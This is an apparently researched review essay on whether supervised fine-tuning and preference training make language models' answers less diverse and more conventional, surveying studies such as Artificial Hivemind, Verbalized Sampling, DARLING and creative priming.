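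*LLM Probability Concentration* suggests that very little imitation could make a model's answers much narrower. In one experiment, a large Llama base model wrote answers, but a smaller assistant model supplied a single word whenever the base model was unsure what came next. Most of these words came near the beginning, and they were enough to bring the branching factor down towards that of a trained assistant. The base model had apparently already learned a narrow way of answering, which a conventional opening could trigger. If SFT teaches a model such openings, it could narrow the rest of each answer even if no evaluator had preferred one position to another.

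### How much can preferences explain?

The preference stage accounts for 10% to 40% of the narrowing in most of these comparisons, although the full range is 6% to about 60%. Preference training therefore contributes to the narrowing, but most of the models tested don't fit the prediction that narrowing appears mainly at that stage. The preference stage accounts for even less of the loss on the contested questions in PRISM, about 14% in the Instruct line and 3% in the Think line, leaving out reinforcement learning. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that SFT largely sets a model's stances.

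These shares include whatever DPO or PPO does to a model regardless of who chose the answers, so the direct effect of evaluators' preferences could be smaller. One way to separate the two is to train a model to imitate the preferred answers and compare the result with DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports this comparison for the Think line. Imitating the preferred answers lowered the model's scores on every evaluation, while DPO on the same data improved the model. The comparison covered performance, not diversity. A diversity score for the imitation model would help to show how much of DPO's narrowing comes from the preferred answers themselves.

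The total effect of preferences could also be much larger than their direct effect, because SFT examples often come from models that have already been through preference training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which supplied some of the Instruct line's examples, were trained with RLHF, and DeepSeek-R1, one of the Think line's two teachers, went through a stage with preference reward models. A model that learns to imitate these models can pick up their evaluators' preferences before its own preference training begins.

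In the Instruct line, DPO accounts for 23 of the 61 points lost during SFT and DPO, or 38%. If half of the 38 points lost during SFT came from the teachers' own preference training, preference training's share would rise to 42 of the 61 points, or 69%. Nobody has measured how much of the SFT loss comes from the teachers' preference training. Researchers could do so by having the SFT-only and preference-trained versions of one teacher answer the same prompts, then training a separate student on each set of answers.

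OpenAI's text-davinci-002 is an early example of the same problem. Anyone comparing training stages would have attributed all of its narrowness to SFT, even though contractors had given top marks to some of the outputs the model was trained to imitate.

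## Do deployed models converge on conventional answers?

Companies rarely release intermediate versions of their commercial assistants, so researchers can't measure the effect of each training stage. They can instead compare the finished assistants' answers with one another and with people's answers. If preference training makes models conform, assistants from different companies should give similar answers, and those should be the answers people give most often.

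To find out whether models' answers are conventional, we need to compare them with people's answers and not just with each other, because models can agree on something few people would say. When *The One-Word Census* asked its 105 models to "pick a word", they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, but most people probably wouldn't pick it.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence of similarity comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, the source of the Infinity-Chat ratings. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of them. Each model answered each prompt 50 times. The average cosine similarity between the vectors of a model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

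Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o come from different companies, but when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and shared several other phrases. Two Qwen models, both from the same company, wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

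Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each prompt and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, those 50 came from about eight different models. If each model had its own distinctive way of answering, they would all have come from one.

### How similar is too similar?

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with random pairs of answers from the whole collection, which had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but nearly all of those pairs answered different prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be more alike than these random pairs, because they share a topic, a language and often a format.

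They proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. Jiang and colleagues had shared the answers of 43 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues sorted these by idea in two ways. They used a clustering algorithm on the vectors, and they also had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, label the main idea of each answer from its text. Here is how often pairs exceeded two levels of similarity:

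| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs from one model (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, sorted by AI labels | 54% | 20% |

(The figures in the top row come from a sampling method intended to increase variety. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, they are at least as high with ordinary sampling.)

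Two answers can have a similarity above 0.8 while expressing different ideas, and much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. But pairs from one model still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

We can use these numbers to estimate how repetitive the models are. Let s be the share of pairs that express the same idea, and let q be the share of different-idea pairs that pass 0.8. Even if every same-idea pair passes, we need

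s + (1 − s) · q = 0.612

which gives s = 43% when q is 0.32 and 52% when q is 0.20. If some same-idea pairs fall below 0.8, s must be higher. A model that chose at random between two equally likely ideas would repeat itself in 50% of pairs, so these models are at least roughly that repetitive. This estimate assumes that two different ideas from one model look no more alike than two from a mixed pool of models. If a model's personal style makes its different ideas look more similar, the true share could be lower.

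A random 50 of the 1,250 answers would come from about 22 different models, which is the number to expect if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. The finding of eight models is well below that, so the models are still partly distinguishable.

### A river and a long tail

In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the answers in two dimensions, they saw "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

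Schaeffer and colleagues made the same request of 15 mostly newer models, 50 times each, and labelled what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. (Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) In the answers Jiang and colleagues collected from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. There was one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones, rather than two clusters.

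This corrects the original description, but it makes the models look more conventional. Many of the rarer metaphors also came from answers that listed several. Of the 37 things the newer models compared time to, 26 appeared only in such answers. Of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river.

Time was an unusually favourable example, though, because individual models repeated themselves more on it than on any of the 11 other topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which included love, silence and the internet. People may also overuse the river metaphor, which goes back to the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a model that uses it constantly could be reproducing human habits accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people online, but they didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most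 of them.

Newer models still seem to give repetitive answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt was 0.805 across the 12 topics, which is consistent with what Jiang and colleagues found.

### Are people more varied?

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplied a human baseline. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote answers of the kind a chatbot might give. Most prompts had about three human answers. The researchers had 23 open models answer each prompt 50 times, and calculated these average similarities:

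| Answers compared | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Same model, repeated samples | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

Comparing different models with different people is fairest, since a single person asked the same question 50 times would probably repeat themselves too. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than people's. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

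Davey and colleagues defend comparing one model with several people. Someone who asks friends for advice hears from many people, while millions of users may ask the same model. The same-model figure is therefore relevant to what a society reads, even if it is an unfair test of the model's imagination.

The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, which could distort the scores, as the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) describes. Davey and colleagues checked this for repeated samples from the same model by cutting every answer to 500 characters and measuring how many four-character sequences two answers shared. The gap between models and people barely changed. They reported no such check for the comparison between different models, where the original gap was less than half as large.

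They also found that when a model translated well into a language, its answers in that language tended to be less varied relative to people's. Some of the variety in weaker models' answers may therefore come from poor writing, so less variety isn't always a loss.

### Do models choose what people already choose most?

Models could be more alike than people without being more conventional. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) tested for conventionality by comparing six models with people on writing maths problems and giving feedback on essays. In both tasks, the models overused the forms that were already most common among people. For example, these are the shares of feedback comments with each feature:

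| Feature | People's comments | Models' comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the student to do something | 47% | 73% |
| Corrects something | 25% | 56% |
| Asks the student to elaborate | 18% | 28% |

Questions and personal reactions to the essay were uncommon in people's comments and even rarer in the models' comments. We would expect this pattern if training enlarges existing majorities. However, a request for feedback may itself suggest that the user wants corrections. The comparison also doesn't show whether the models would have taught better if they had asked more questions.

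In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) examined which individual human answers models miss. They used three tasks: finding unusual uses for everyday objects, listing words with unrelated meanings, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They represented every answer as a vector and counted a human answer as covered if any model answer fell within a fixed distance of it. In their example, four people each suggest one use for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. If a model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash, it covers three of the four human answers.

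For comparison, Yang and colleagues measured how well an equally large sample of other people covered the same answers. They tested five open models at two temperatures:

| Task | Other people | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual uses | 89% | 21% | 50% |
| Unrelated words | 89% | 22% | 55% |
| Fan fiction | 89% | 40% | 53% |

Both the models and other people missed unusual human answers more often than typical ones, but the gap between models and people was wider for the unusual answers. Each additional model helped less, and the combined answers of several models still covered less than a single sample of people did.

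The models were also slightly less likely than a randomly chosen person to give an answer unlike any in the human sample. At the higher temperature, 92% to 97% of their answers were close to some human answer, depending on the task. The range for other people's answers was 90% to 93%.

This is some of the best evidence that models give conventional answers as well as similar ones. But Yang and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models, up to 32 billion parameters, and the missed answers weren't necessarily better. The fan fiction passages that one model reached were more likely to feature the original characters, settings and dialogue. Those it missed were more likely to bring in characters from outside the Harry Potter universe or to be written in fragments. Either could be inventive, but the fragments could also be just careless.

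### Chatbots and web searches

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) studied how widely models draw on human knowledge, which is hard to measure with creative prompts. They compared the factual claims in 27 models' answers with those on web pages. The models answered 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. Another model split the answers into about 70 million claims, and an algorithm grouped claims that meant the same thing.

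They measured diversity as

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims that fall into group i. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and the other three 10% each, D falls to about 2.6, because the rare claims add less variety. Wright and colleagues adjusted the samples so that a model wouldn't score higher just for producing more claims.

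The top 40 Google results for a topic had an average diversity score of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the press release for the study, describes GPT-5's information as at least 18.7% less varied than Google's. The paper instead reports that the search results were at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less diverse than the search results.

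This headline figure makes most models look better than they are. Based on Wright and colleagues' estimated averages, a typical model scored about 940 when answering from memory, less than a third of the search score. When the researchers gave models relevant passages from web pages, the typical score rose to about 1,600. Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones, and the researchers think this may be because larger models memorise more.

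These scores describe what a whole population of users might see, since one user rarely reads 40 web pages or asks a chatbot 200 versions of the same question. The web pages also had many authors, while each model is a single source. A page full of rumours could raise the score, because a more diverse collection of claims isn't necessarily more accurate or more relevant, as Wright and colleagues acknowledge.

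The measure also counts claims rather than conclusions, so a model that adds obscure details to a biography of Marine Le Pen scores as more diverse even if it doesn't depart from any accepted view of her. The results are therefore good evidence that chatbots repeat a narrower set of facts than is found on the web, but much weaker evidence that they avoid unpopular opinions.

The models seemed to favour accounts written in English. For topics tied to eight countries, Wright and colleagues matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The English articles were significantly better represented for five of the countries, and the local-language articles for none. The researchers asked their questions in English, which may partly explain the result. But someone who asks in English about another country's history is likely to get the version that English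 speakers already know.

### Are models becoming more alike?

Wright and colleagues found that diversity increased over about three years in every model family except Qwen. Patel, Crossman and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026). They tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and compared answers only between models from different companies. They measured distance as 1 minus cosine similarity, so a lower distance means more similar answers.

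When the models listed unusual uses for objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the Infinity-Chat prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the trend was downward every time.

The two results are compatible because Wright and colleagues measured the range of claims each model makes, while Patel and colleagues measured how much models differ from one another. Suppose one model makes claims A, B and C in 2023, and another makes claims D, E and F. If both make all six in 2026, each model's range has doubled, but the two models no longer differ.

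The large drop on unusual uses may also be partly due to presentation. Patel and colleagues treated each model's whole list as a single text, so lists with similar lengths and layouts could look more alike even if the ideas differed as much as before. They recommend checking for this. They also interpret the trend as a sign that models are becoming less creative, which doesn't follow, because if every model started giving the same excellent answer, they would be both more alike and more creative.

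### Original answers, repetitive sets

Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on several standard creativity tests. 刘 (2026), in *AI与人*, reports that the study included 22 models and 102 people, and that the models' ideas were individually more original than people's but more alike as a group. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* reports that models individually scored at or slightly above the human average on most tasks. Models from the same company were especially similar.

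These findings are consistent because a test can score an answer as original if few people would think of it, however often the model repeats it. Suppose one in 200 people working alone suggests a certain use for a brick, while a model always suggests it. If 1,000 people ask the model, each gets an answer that is rare among people, but the group has only one idea.

Patel and colleagues cite results from a test that asks for words with unrelated meanings. The word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists, even though the models scored above the average person. Patel and colleagues also cite a study in which writers who received ideas from AI produced short stories that readers judged more creative, but the stories were more alike. The models' advantage over the average person is uncertain, because a larger comparison they cite, with 9,198 people and more than 215,000 model responses,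 found people slightly more creative on the word test.

In tests like these, models are asked for unusual answers to questions that have no accepted view, so a model that can think of a strange use for a brick may still give the standard answer about free will.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers who study language models and related systems. Some of them wrote research proposals, a language model wrote others on the same topics, and expert reviewers judged them without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers'. But in a batch of 4,000 ideas from the model, only about 200 were distinct.

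In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested how well the ideas worked in practice. They randomly assigned ideas from people and from a model to 43 researchers, who carried them out and wrote short papers on the results. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores for the model's ideas fell much more than scores for people's, and the model's advantage disappeared.

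The reviewers gave the model credit for novelty, which is evidence against the view that evaluators always mark down unexpected ideas. However, they had to score novelty explicitly, and people comparing two chatbot answers usually don't. The later drop also shows how hard it is to judge a new idea before anyone has tried it. If developers had rewarded the model based on the reviewers' first impressions, they would have encouraged ideas that looked new and promising but didn't work as well as expected.

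### Why would different companies' models agree?

Preference training could make models alike if different companies' evaluators share the same expectations. Models could also be alike because companies train on much of the same public text, and perhaps on answers written by one another's models. Jiang and colleagues list shared data and contamination by model-written text among the possible causes, but say the exact causes remain unclear. Patel and colleagues say their analysis can't account for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

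If two companies train their assistants on example answers that one supplier generated with a single model, both assistants might compare time to a river even if neither company's evaluators had ever judged one metaphor against another. Policies that companies share, such as political neutrality, can also make their models' answers alike.

Davey and colleagues suggest that the OLMo-2 and Mistral models gave more varied answers because their developers steered them less heavily. They describe this as speculation, and the model families also differ in their data and in how well they handle each language. They argue that the similarity across languages rules out reinforcement learning as the only cause. But preference training done mostly in English could easily affect a model's answers in other languages too, so reinforcement learning could still be the only cause.

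A better test would follow several companies' models from the base model to the finished assistant and have people answer the same prompts. If the base models already chose the river about as often as the assistants did, preference training couldn't be the main reason. If models from different companies became more alike mainly during preference training, even though the companies used different example answers and evaluators, evaluators' shared expectations would be a much more plausible explanation. In *The One-Word Census*, most of the movement towards other models' answers came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning.

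Even this test wouldn't show whether models defer too much to accepted views, because a metaphor or a use for a brick can't be wrong in the way a verdict on free will can. To test that, researchers would need questions on which specialists agree that a particular argument against the accepted view is strong. They could then compare how often assistants accept that argument with how often they accept an equally strong argument for the accepted view. If assistants accepted the argument for the accepted view much more often, they would be favouring that view more than the arguments warrant.

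## Does changing the reward or the prompt bring unusual answers back?

The reward formula from Zhang and colleagues suggests a way to test whether evaluators' preferences make a model conventional. A developer could estimate how much evaluators favour typical text, subtract that amount from the reward, and train a second model with everything else unchanged. If the second model gave more unusual answers of the same quality, the evaluators' preference for typical text probably made the first model more conventional.

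The remedies that researchers have tried are less targeted. Most add a reward for variety, and a strong enough reward might make a model more varied even if supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had caused the entire loss of variety. A successful remedy therefore shows that rewards can control how varied a model is, but it is only weak evidence that the original reward made the model less varied.

### Changing the penalty

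Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues proposed, leaves the evaluators' choices alone and changes the KL penalty. The part of the penalty that rewards variety gets its own weight, written λ here, while the other part keeps the weight β. The objective becomes

average of r(x, y) + λ · H(π) + β · average of log π₀(y | x)

and the ideal solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(β/λ) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

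If λ equals β, this is the ordinary solution. Otherwise it is the ordinary solution raised to the power β/λ and rescaled. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and ordinary training makes the conventional one 99 times as likely as the other. With λ at twice β, the ratio falls to the square root of 99, or about 10, so the unusual answer's share rises from 1% to about 9%. The method can make an unusual answer less rare, but it can't make that answer more likely than the conventional one. It also raises the probability of a bad answer as much as that of an equally rare good one.

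Slocum and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B, a small open model. After ordinary DPO, the model's two-sentence stories about a doctor often used the same name, Dr Amelia. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced strings of nonsense. With λ at twice β, the stories varied about as much as they did at the higher temperature, but stayed mostly readable.

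Some of the recovered variety was useful. Slocum and colleagues gave models 128 attempts at each of the hardest problems from GSM8K, the school maths test. Ordinary DPO found the right answer at least once on 49% of these problems, DPO at a slightly higher temperature on 54%, and Soft Preference Learning on 58%. With only one attempt, ordinary DPO was slightly ahead, and it also did better on most of the easier problems. Soft Preference Learning's advantage was less consistent when they used a sampling method that filters out very improbable words.

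These experiments kept the evaluators' choices the same, so they test how strongly training amplifies a preference but can't show whether that preference was biased to begin with.

### Paying for rare answers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes which answers count as preferred. The model writes a batch of answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The preferred answer is the rarest one above a quality threshold the developer sets, and the rejected answer is the most common one below it.

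DivPO favours the most unusual answer among those that score above a threshold. Suppose a model writes ten metaphors for time and six pass, five comparing time to a river and one to a pickpocket. Training then favours the pickpocket metaphor, even if all five river metaphors scored higher. A slight preference for familiar answers in the scoring therefore doesn't matter as long as the unusual answer passes. If the preference is strong enough to push that answer below the threshold, DivPO doesn't help.

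Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING) instead multiplies an answer's quality score by a diversity score. A classifier sorts a batch of G answers into groups that mean the same thing, and each answer's diversity score is

(G − size of its group) / (G − 1)

In a batch of eight with six rivers, one thief and one pickpocket, each river scores 2/7, or about 0.29, while the thief and the pickpocket each score 1. The reward multiplies this score by the quality score, so a river would need 3.5 times the quality score to get the same reward. A rare answer that makes no sense still gets very little reward because its quality score is low.

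Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, compared DARLING with two other methods on Qwen3-8B, another small open model. One was DGRPO, which also multiplies quality by diversity but measures diversity by the distance between the answers' vectors. The other was their own method, creative priming, in which one model writes a short instruction (a "primer") for each prompt and a second model answers the prompt using the primer. Training changes only the first model, rewarding it when the second model's answers are good and varied.

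They separate the two models because rewarding an original answer makes the model more likely to repeat it, and a repeated answer is no longer original. Rewarding a way of coming up with answers should avoid this.

They also trained a version of each method with an extra reward for "deviation", meaning distance from what the model said before training. Each model then answered 100 open-ended prompts 64 times. An AI judge scored quality out of 100. The last column counts distinct answers that were at least as good as the original model's average and clearly different from all 64 of its answers:

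| Method | Quality | Diversity | Distinct answers both new and good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 90.5 | 12.3 | none, by definition |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 11.7 | 1.8 |
| DGRPO | 87.5 | 26.0 | 6.0 |
| Creative priming | 88.2 | 31.2 | 16.1 |
| DARLING with deviation | 88.4 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| DGRPO with deviation | 77.3 | 34.0 | 7.6 |
| Creative priming with deviation | 85.7 | 33.4 | 22.8 |

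The details of the reward matter. The original DARLING raised quality but left diversity about the same, while adding a reward for deviation raised its count of answers that were both new and good from 1.8 to 16.4. However, these figures come from the developers of a competing method and cover only one small model.

A high diversity score can also reflect a change of style. With the deviation reward, DGRPO shortened the average answer from 261 tokens to 23. When Albalak and colleagues increased the number of answers sampled and scored per prompt during training from eight to 64, the answers moved further from the original model's, but quality fell to 69.1 and the number of distinct ideas also dropped.

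Part of the benefit of creative priming did not come from the reward. When an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B wrote the primers, diversity still rose from 12.3 to 20.6, and quality didn't fall.

### A judge that only looks for faults

In another experiment, Albalak and colleagues changed only how an AI judge scored the primers during training. The usual judge averaged scores for five good qualities, such as being specific to the prompt and suggesting a way to think about it. The alternative judge started every primer at 100 points and deducted some for each fault, such as generic advice or a pile of unrelated strategies. A primer without these faults could get full marks even if it contained no good ideas.

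Without the deviation reward, the fault-finding judge reduced the number of new and good answers from 16.1 to 10.4, while quality stayed about the same. Albalak and colleagues explain that the model settled on safe primers that "do little to diversify the responses". Their numbers don't support a claim that strong, because diversity was 27.5, more than twice the score without a primer. Other parts of the reward still rewarded variety. With the deviation reward added, the two judges gave similar results.

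Of the reward experiments here, this one is the most relevant to how evaluators could make a model conventional. Giving no credit for good ideas was enough to make the answers less original, even though the fault-finding judge had no rule against originality. An evaluator who looks only for mistakes in essays could have the same effect, although the judge in this experiment graded instructions rather than finished answers.

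### Rewarding viewpoints and research ideas

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* rewards small models for covering several viewpoints in one answer, which is closer to handling contested questions than writing metaphors or stories is. The training data were social situations, each with a reference list of at least five viewpoints, mostly written by a language model and reviewed by people. The model being trained wrote its own list of viewpoints, and a program matched each one to at most one viewpoint on the reference list. The reward rose with the share of reference viewpoints matched, and it also included credit for avoiding repetition and following a set format.

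With a plain prompt, Qwen2.5-3B scored 16.6 on a measure of how well its answers covered the reference viewpoints. Asking it for several viewpoints raised the score to 27.2, and training raised it to 46.7 without that request. The request alone raised the score about a third as much as training did.

This reward can bring back known positions, but it discourages new ones. Suppose an answer matches four of five reference viewpoints. If the model replaces one of those four with a sound argument that isn't on the list, the answer's coverage falls from 80% to 60%. Training on this reward could make a model much better at presenting the free will debate while further discouraging it from adding new arguments.

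In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) rewarded new ideas directly. They gave a model the title of a US government research grant and had it develop a long-term research proposal in up to five steps. At each step it could search for papers, simulate a debate, challenge an assumption or write. For the first three actions, it chose how adventurous to be. When challenging an assumption, for example, it could question a detail of the current proposal or something the whole field believes.

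An AI judge scored the finished proposal on its originality compared with existing papers, its feasibility and its relevance. The reward was the average of the three scores. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1. A routine proposal that scores 0.3 for originality, 0.9 for feasibility and 0.9 for relevance gets a reward of 0.70, while a much more original one that scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 gets 0.73. So originality can make up for some doubt about whether a plan will work. But the feasibility score is that of the plan's weakest part, so one impossible experiment lowers the reward a lot.

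Kargupta and colleagues report that training widened the range of research directions by 27.8%, raised originality by up to 66.2 percentage points, and raised predicted impact by up to 32.0 percentage points. These are substantive ideas, so the result is more relevant to the claim about conformity than a wider choice of metaphors would be. But the training started from base models, so it can't have restored anything that preference training had removed. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* suggests that predicted impact may be a poor guide to how well a proposal would work.

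### Asking for several answers at once

Users can't change a model's reward, but they can change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues proposed Verbalized Sampling, a method in which the user asks for several answers and a probability for each. In their example, a model produced the same joke about coffee all five times it was asked for one. When asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it produced five different ones.

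The proposed explanation is that the most likely reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most likely reply to a request for a set of jokes with probabilities is a varied set. When asked to name a US state, a model answered California 95% of the time. When it gave probabilities for all the states, they closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text.

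These were the average diversity scores across several models on three creative writing tasks:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Verbalized Sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. A plain list achieved 59% of that gain on stories, 66% on poems and 89% on jokes. People who compared pairs of outputs also judged those from Verbalized Sampling the most varied.

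Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found even less benefit from asking for probabilities. They added up the quality scores of all the distinct answers in a set and divided by the highest possible total. For 50 answers to open-ended prompts, GPT-4o scored 11.0% when asked to list as many answers as possible and 8.7% when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B scored 10.0% and 9.2%. Verbalized Sampling scored slightly higher in some of their other comparisons, but they concluded that it was no better overall than asking for a plain list.

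In both studies, most of the increase in diversity seems to come from asking for many answers at once. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting could raise diversity.

### Suppressed or erased?

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if a different prompt brings unusual answers back, training can't have erased the model's ability to produce them. In the ideal solution, too, training can make an answer too rare for anyone to see, but it never reduces the answer's probability to zero.

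The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested Tülu 3, the open training recipe described earlier, on poems. The 70-billion-parameter base model had a diversity score of 45.4. With a plain prompt, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, the score after DPO was about 30, higher than the SFT model's score with a plain prompt. The DPO model therefore kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity with Verbalized Sampling, compared with 23.8% with a plain prompt. This suggests that much of the apparent loss at both stages depended on the prompt.

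Karouzos and colleagues take the opposite view, that developers can't restore the lost variety just by changing how a model is used. They found that switching off the models' written reasoning restored little variety. But the models still gave one answer at a time, so the experiment didn't test asking for a list of answers. The models were also small, and Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from Verbalized Sampling as smaller ones.

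Prompts may not recover everything. In the Tülu 3 test, a third of the base model's diversity was still missing, although some of it may have been incoherent text. A model writing a list can also avoid repeating earlier poems because they are in its context, whereas the base model wrote each poem separately. A list may therefore raise the diversity score without bringing back the poems that training suppressed.

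Creative priming raises a similar problem. Albalak and colleagues gave four commercial models primers written by a small model they had trained, and diversity rose by a factor of 2.5 to 4.6. In 64 answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an average of 2.8 distinct ideas without primers and 28.5 with them. Claude could evidently write those answers, but some of the ideas may have come from the primers. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked what a time traveller notices first. The primer suggested an object that shouldn't exist in that era, such as a hand-carved wooden tablet glowing with blue light, and the model described a hand-carved obsidian tablet with glowing metal strands.

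To find out whether training suppresses unusual answers or erases them, researchers could sample a base model thousands of times, pick out good answers that it gives about 1% of the time, and check whether prompts that ask for a list bring those same answers back after each stage of training. If they do, training only suppressed the answers. If the lists are varied but still lack those answers, training has come close to erasing them.

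For most users, it makes little difference whether training has removed unusual answers or only suppressed them. Someone who asks once for a metaphor, with an ordinary prompt, gets the common river metaphor rather than the unusual pickpocket one either way.

### Are the recovered answers any good?

Zhang and colleagues report that Verbalized Sampling didn't reduce factual accuracy and had little effect on the quality scores an AI judge gave the creative writing. The people in their study rated only how different the outputs were, so we don't know whether people thought the poems recovered by this method were better or worse.

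Albalak and colleagues tested newer models and found that Verbalized Sampling left quality about the same for two Claude models but lowered it from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4 and from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano. Out of 64 answers, only about six to ten were distinct, clearly new and at least as good as the model's usual answers. So a good part of what Verbalized Sampling brings back is either close to those usual answers or worse. Combining the method with creative priming raised the number to between 26 and 33.

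Lists also have drawbacks. Liu and colleagues found that models' answers were worse on average when they listed many than when they gave one at a time, and that quality declined further down the list. The listed answers were also about two-thirds shorter. A shorter answer may be fine for a joke, but a new argument about free will needs room for its premises and replies to objections.

However, Liu and colleagues' quality scores came from a reward model. Later items on a list are likely to be less typical, so if reward models undervalue unfamiliar answers, some of the decline could come from the scoring. The AI judge in *Creative Priming* could instead have overrated unusual answers, because it counted surprise as part of quality. It gave 91 out of 100 to a joke about someone who tries to paint a wall and paints only their own face. The joke is unlike the original model's, but it isn't obviously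 funny.

Correct maths solutions are much stronger evidence of quality. The extra problems solved with Soft Preference Learning show that at least some suppressed answers were correct. But these were school maths problems with known solutions, so solving them doesn't show that the model can be right when it departs from an accepted view.

### What about unconventional opinions?

Slocum and colleagues came closest to testing opinions. They had models respond 32 times to each of 60 political statements, and another model scored each response on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. With λ at twice β, the responses covered a wider range of positions than after ordinary DPO. Raising the temperature had a similar effect but made the writing worse.

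One statement was that class divides people more than nationality does. The DPO model's answer was that both matter and that the issue needs a nuanced understanding. The model trained with Soft Preference Learning answered that class is often the stronger force, but supported this with a garbled passage attributed to the writer Frantz Fanon. This answer took a clearer position, but it was badly argued and the position is not unusual. Agreeing in some answers and disagreeing in others makes a model's output more varied without adding anything to the debate.

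No published study seems to have used a new reward or prompt to recover well-argued unconventional positions on a question like free will. A model asked for five views of free will with their probabilities could list five textbook positions. Asking for improbable views might bring up less familiar ones, but an argument can be improbable because it is original or because it is confused. Researchers would need specialists to judge the arguments without knowing which prompt or model produced them, and to count the sound ones that go against the accepted view.

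Even if the answers include good arguments, someone has to pick them out. A program can do that for maths problems, but a user with 64 answers about free will would probably read a few of them or ask an AI judge for the best. A judge that prefers familiar text or looks only for faults could discard the unusual arguments that the prompt had recovered.
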